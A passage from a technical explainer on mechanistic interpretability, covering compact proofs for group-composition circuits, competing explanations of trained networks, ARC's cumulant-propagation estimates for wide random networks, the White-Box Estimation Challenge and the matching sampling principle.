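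Neither team had explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so five points need at least 25 neurons. This also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another. The rarer kind needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

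To compare the explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned them into compact proofs, as Gross and colleagues had done for Max-of-K. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, running it once gives the correct answer's lead over the other answers for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the ideal network's, and counts a pair as correct only if the lead is larger than that difference.

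| Method, for 100 networks trained on S₅ | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and 0% for about half. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that 45 of those networks didn't fit their account. In some, neurons that should have shared a direction didn't, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the other 55 networks. That figure depends on sorting the networks after the bounds had failed, although the defects are visible in the weights.

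Saving a second and a half matters only because it shows that the explanation replaces some of the checking. Checking a table of all the answers would have certified all 100 networks without showing that 45 of them work differently from the rest.

The 0% for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues had to decide how to turn a rival team's informal account into a proof. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions may be too pessimistic. But they also found real omissions in the account. It doesn't specify which of many possible values the neurons use, and some choices would make the network fail. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, the results went in the same direction, so an explanation can pass these tests without being right.

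### Whether there is one right explanation

In 2025, researchers again argued that Clock and Pizza are the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, neurons that share a frequency respond to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and combining several frequencies narrows the possibilities to one answer. In the paper's account, the two kinds of network still differ in their details.

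In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons belonging to each learned representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention use the same algorithm and equivalent representations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered.

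Part of this dispute is about how much detail an algorithm includes. A description in terms of remainders can cover both kinds of network, but predicting which sums a network will answer with the lowest confidence requires knowing whether its scores depend on a − b. The type of attention isn't enough to determine this, since Yip and colleagues' Pizza network had mostly Clock-like scores.

More generally, the usual tests may be unable to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), used networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that all passed. They found this ambiguity at every stage of the process.

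Having several possible explanations for the same network is less of a problem for some standards than for others. An accuracy guarantee is valid whichever explanation led to it, and two explanations can have equally low scores under surprise accounting. But anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm has to rule out the alternatives, and the tests in these papers mostly checked whether one proposed explanation was good enough.

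*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the question in language models from three families. It tests every subset of a small group of neurons to find how many are necessary and whether separate parts of the group can each perform the task alone. If they can, removing one part may change nothing, and a researcher relying on that test would wrongly conclude that the part has no role.

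## Wide random networks: estimating the average output without cases or samples

Nearly all the networks discussed so far were trained, and explaining them meant finding the structure that training put into their weights. A network with random weights has no such structure, so we can estimate its behaviour without first finding an explanation. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues showed that for wide random networks, an estimate calculated from the weights can be more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

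Their networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n ReLU neurons each, and n outputs. Each layer has its own n × n matrix of weights, which the researchers draw independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The networks have no biases, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs from the weights of one particular network.

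Checking every region is infeasible. With n = 256, the first layer has 256 neurons and 256 inputs, and every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs for some input, so the first layer alone creates 2²⁵⁶ regions, or about 10⁷⁷. The second layer adds more. The method instead describes how the values in each layer are distributed, using a limited set of summary numbers, and calculates each layer's summary from the previous layer's.

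### From one neuron to the next layer

Suppose the sum entering a ReLU neuron is a standard Gaussian z. Negative values contribute nothing, so the neuron's average output is

(1/√(2π)) ∫ z e^(−z²/2) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, for z from 0 to ∞,

because the integral itself equals 1. The average of the squared output is 1/2, half the average of z². The output's variance is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.

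If the sum is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ instead, the average output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.

In the next layer the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian. For example, suppose a neuron receives ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(x₁). This sum has mean 0 and variance 2 × 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If we treat it as Gaussian, we get an average output of 0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. The true average is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high.

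The Gaussian formula works much better in a wide layer, because a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian. If 128 neurons raise the sum and 128 lower it with equal strength, the formula is off by only about 0.04%.

### Passing cumulants through a network

The summary numbers that Wu and colleagues use are cumulants. The first-order cumulant of a quantity X is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of X and Y is their covariance, which measures how they vary together. (The covariance of X with itself is its variance.) The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is what remains of the average of XYZ after accounting for means and covariances:

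E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

Here E means average and κ means cumulant. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips that come out as +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Each variable has mean 0, and any two of them are independent, so the covariances are also 0. But XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] = 1.

In a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants of order three and above are zero. Means and covariances therefore give a Gaussian approximation, and higher-order cumulants correct it. In the example with two neurons, adding the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to about 0.313, which is still too high. With so few neurons, the distribution is too far from Gaussian for small corrections to be enough.

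Cumulant propagation, a method that ARC introduced in 2022, carries a list of cumulants through the network. At the start, each input has variance 1 and all other cumulants are 0. Each layer then updates the list in two steps.

The first step is multiplying by the weight matrix W, and its effect can be calculated exactly. It turns the list of means μ into Wμ and the table of covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ. Higher-order tables change in the same way, with one copy of W for each index.

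The ReLU step is approximate. If we keep only means and covariances, we treat the sums entering the neurons as jointly Gaussian. The formula above gives each neuron's new mean, and a similar one gives its variance. For two neurons, we multiply the old covariance by each neuron's probability of being active. For example, if both sums have mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, each neuron is active half the time and the new covariance is about 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025, compared with the exact value of 0.0258.

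This shortcut works because the covariance between different neurons is small, typically around 1/√n. It fails when we pair a neuron with itself, because the old variance is 1. The shortcut then gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately, and treat repeated neurons in the higher orders similarly. When they removed this refinement and another that corrects the odd orders, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

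### Choosing how many cumulants to keep

A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 65,536 covariances, 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many of these are repeats, because listing the same neurons in a different sequence gives the same value. Keeping more orders improves the estimate but takes more computation, so the best order to stop at, K, depends on how much computation is available.

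Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. They also found a compact way to store the largest table, which needs only about n² numbers for the third order instead of n³. Leaving out constant factors and the number of layers, the method scales as follows:

| Highest order K | Squared error | Operations | Runs possible with the same operations |
|---|---|---|---|
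| 1 | 1/n | n² | a few |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n² |

Sampling with n runs has a squared error of about 1/n, so at orders two and three the deduction is much more accurate if n is large enough. But constant factors matter in practice. At width 256 with four hidden layers, a third-order calculation takes about as much computation as 5,695 runs, not 256.

The main theorem compares how long the two methods take to reach the same accuracy. To get the squared error down to 1/N of a single run's variance, sampling needs N runs and about N × n² operations. The deductive method needs about N × n operations, which is n times fewer. This holds on average over random networks with a fixed number of layers, provided N is at least about n² but no larger than some fixed power of n. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial rather than ReLU, though Wu and colleagues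 think it can be extended. It also doesn't establish how wide a network has to be before the advantage appears, so they measured that.

### Measured errors

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, keeping cumulants of at most order four. They averaged the squared error over all outputs and five sets of random weights. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs per network, far more than was practical for any of the tested methods.

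| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Result against sampling with the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | worse than sampling once fourth-order cumulants are included |

With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across budgets spanning a factor of ten million. The researchers also compared their method with a refined kind of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, which improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10. The activation functions GELU and tanh gave results similar to ReLU's.

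The method does poorly on narrow networks, where keeping more cumulants can even increase the error. It also gets less accurate with depth, because each layer's approximation feeds into the next, a problem sampling doesn't have. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree.

Operation counts also make the method look somewhat better than it does when measured by running time. By that measure it often does worse than sampling, which ARC attributes to not having seriously tried to optimise the code for hardware.

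### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC runs a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to improve the results for deep networks. Entrants submit a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The ranking depends on the squared error, with a bonus of up to a factor of two for using less than the full budget. Sampling is allowed, but ARC said when announcing the contest that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

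The warm-up round used networks 256 wide and 8 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next round quadrupled both the depth, to 32 layers, and the compute budget. In both rounds, the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, if a multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods at that depth, used in Phase 1, tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider (1,024) and shallower (16 layers) so that cumulant methods would be more competitive.

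In Phase 1, L/n was 32/256 = 1/8, so the conjectured error formula gives third-order cumulants a squared error of about (1/8)³, or 0.002. Sampling with 65,000 runs has an error of 0.000015 in the same units, about 130 times lower. In Phase 2, L/n is 1/64 and the formula gives 0.0000038, about a quarter of sampling's error. These figures are only a rough guide, because they set an unknown constant to 1 and assume that a third-order calculation fits within the budget.

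As of early October 2026, the contest has no final results. Phase 2 closes on 17 October, and AIcrowd was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries on new networks when it announced Phase 2. A participant wrote on the contest forum that winners will be announced on 15 November. The contest awards prizes for ideas as well as scores. In the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the judges say they are most interested in mechanistic methods and less in ones that rely heavily on sampling.

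The Phase 1 outcome doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which is about the best possible method rather than the best one entrants found in six weeks. But so far, the clear advantage over sampling is limited to networks that are much wider than they are deep.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC sees random networks as one case of its broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. In the simplest version, ARC claims that every network architecture has an estimator of the following kind. For any weights, there is an explanation, no longer than a constant times the size of the weights, that lets the estimator meet three conditions for every number of runs N:

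- it takes at most a constant times as long as N runs of the network,
- its squared error is at most V/N, where V is the variance of a single run's output,
- it is mechanistic.

The estimator must stay within the time and error limits of sampling with N runs. The explanation describes structure that the estimator would otherwise miss. ARC gives the example of a circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on random bits. The output is true 1/8 of the time, because both brackets contain x₂. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats them as independent gets 1/16. An explanation that identifies the shared input lets the estimator correct its answer without running the circuit.

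This version of the principle is too easy to satisfy. The explanation for M(16,10) could be just the number 95.3%. The estimator would meet the time and error limits by repeating that number, without using any information about how the network works.

ARC's solution is to give the network an additional input, c, called the context. The estimator receives c and estimates the average output over the other input, x. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be at most 1/N of the average variance. The explanation can't depend on c, so it has to help the estimator with contexts chosen after it was written.

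In M(16,10), for instance, c could be the first three numbers in the list. The estimator would then have to estimate the network's accuracy on lists that begin with those three numbers. An explanation that contained only the overall accuracy would be little help, and there are far too many possible beginnings to write down an answer for each. ARC requires the estimator to be accurate only on average over contexts, because a context could encode a complicated program whose structure an explanation written beforehand couldn't describe.

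For random networks, ARC treats all the weights as the context, which leaves nothing for an explanation to describe. The estimator therefore has to work without an explanation, so the success of cumulant propagation supports only the part of the principle that involves no explanations.

The full conjecture is much stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that, if it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play.

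### Random half-spaces and other products

Before turning to random networks, ARC solved a simpler problem about cones. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, the set of points on its side of a plane through the origin. The problem is to find the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces, which is also the probability that k random neurons in a single layer are all active. The angle formula that worked for M(4,3) doesn't extend to many dimensions.

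ARC's method starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies it by one condition at a time, each equal to 1 inside its half-space and 0 outside. After each multiplication, the method replaces the result with the closest polynomial of low degree, which keeps the expression from becoming unmanageably large. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. The permitted degree rises with the budget, much as the order of the cumulants does. ARC also had to find an efficient way to compute the polynomials, because the obvious approach takes N² steps, while sampling takes N runs.

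The same idea applies whenever the output is a product of many random factors. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers two more examples:

- **Random logical formulas.** Each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR, and an assignment has to satisfy every clause. A single clause holds for 7/8 of all assignments, so a first guess for ten clauses is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. The method then has to account for clauses that share variables.
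- **Random permanents.** For a square table of zeros and ones, the permanent counts the ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice.

After each multiplication, the method keeps the information most likely to affect the final average. The remaining factors come from a known distribution, so the method can predict which features of the current function they are likely to interact with.

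ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and logical formulas, apart from logarithmic factors, but are further behind on permanents of matrices of zeros and ones. These results come from ARC's internal notes, which it hasn't yet turned into a paper. The methods work when the random factors are highly symmetric, so they don't carry over directly to trained networks.

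### Rare events

Deduction could help most with events that sampling almost never encounters. ARC wants to estimate the probability that an AI system produces a catastrophic output, so that developers can train the system to avoid such outputs even if none occur in testing.

Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need to sample about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, which ARC says takes about 3 million runs in total. These estimates would be very rough, because each condition appears only about once in a million runs. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take around 300 million runs, still more than a billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

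Most of the saving comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than 10⁻¹⁸. A few million samples might reveal that strong a connection, but they couldn't rule out a weaker one that raises the probability only to 10⁻¹². Knowledge of the independence has to come from understanding the network, and if that understanding is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

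Wu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of rare event. They replaced the last ReLU layer of their random networks with a threshold, so that each neuron outputs 1 if its input sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability that its input sum exceeds 3. They estimated this probability using third-order cumulants and compared the results with sampling limited to 5,695 runs.

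Estimating the probability p of an event from N runs gives a squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero gives p². Guessing zero is therefore better once p falls below 1/N, which is about 1 in 5,700 here. The cumulant method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, 100 times lower than 1/N. It remained better than every other method in the test until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

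Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by reducing an estimate of its error instead of the error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates became less reliable as training made the smaller network less random. The hope is that a network would learn to avoid a dangerous event it had never encountered, because the estimate would include it.

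### From random to trained weights

These methods don't extend to M(16,10), for several reasons. With 16 neurons and ten steps, its L/n is 0.625, so even if the conjectured formula applied, each additional order of cumulants would reduce the squared error by less than half. ARC also expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the networks it has solved, because reusing weights makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. ARC had no method for random recurrent networks when it set out the principle.

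The largest obstacle is training. Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order departures from a Gaussian matter most, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. ARC hopes to supply advice on which ones to keep and to update it at each training step.

So far, ARC has reported partial progress on a very restricted case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. The method describes the network as a polynomial in its inputs and uses the important coefficients, which are supplied as advice, to write the answer as an infinite sum. ARC can approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. For layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking for a faster way and thought the finished method might be slower than sampling in practice.

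Even if the principle is true, it implies only that a good explanation exists. Explanations may still be too hard to find, a worry that David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, raised in a series of posts on obstacles to the center's agenda. Cryptography gives a reason to take this worry seriously. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, a short explanation could exist that no one could recover.

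ARC replies that it plans to build the explanation during training, when the structure first appears. In its "train and explain" version of the principle, an explaining algorithm tracks the training process and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

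The explaining algorithm doesn't have to prove its claims. Suppose training consisted of generating many random networks and keeping the one with the most unusual average output. No pattern in the chosen weights would explain that average, but an algorithm that tracked the selection could report it, and the estimator could use the report without a proof.

It is less clear what form an explanation should take. One of ARC's ideas was a shorter description from which a computer can quickly reconstruct the weights, on the assumption that any structure makes the weights compressible. ARC no longer thinks this works as originally stated, because a network might begin by putting its weights through a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights wouldn't reveal it.

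Very short descriptions also tend to be slow to use. In principle, the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine the game-playing network AlphaZero, but reconstructing its weights from them means repeating all of its training. ARC's latest research overview suggests a series of descriptions instead, each longer than the last but faster to run.

The overview gives one researcher's view. He notes that Matolcsi's posts predate much of what ARC now considers central to its agenda, but says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He writes that success on simple examples would be a major step, while "continued failure will be a huge red flag".
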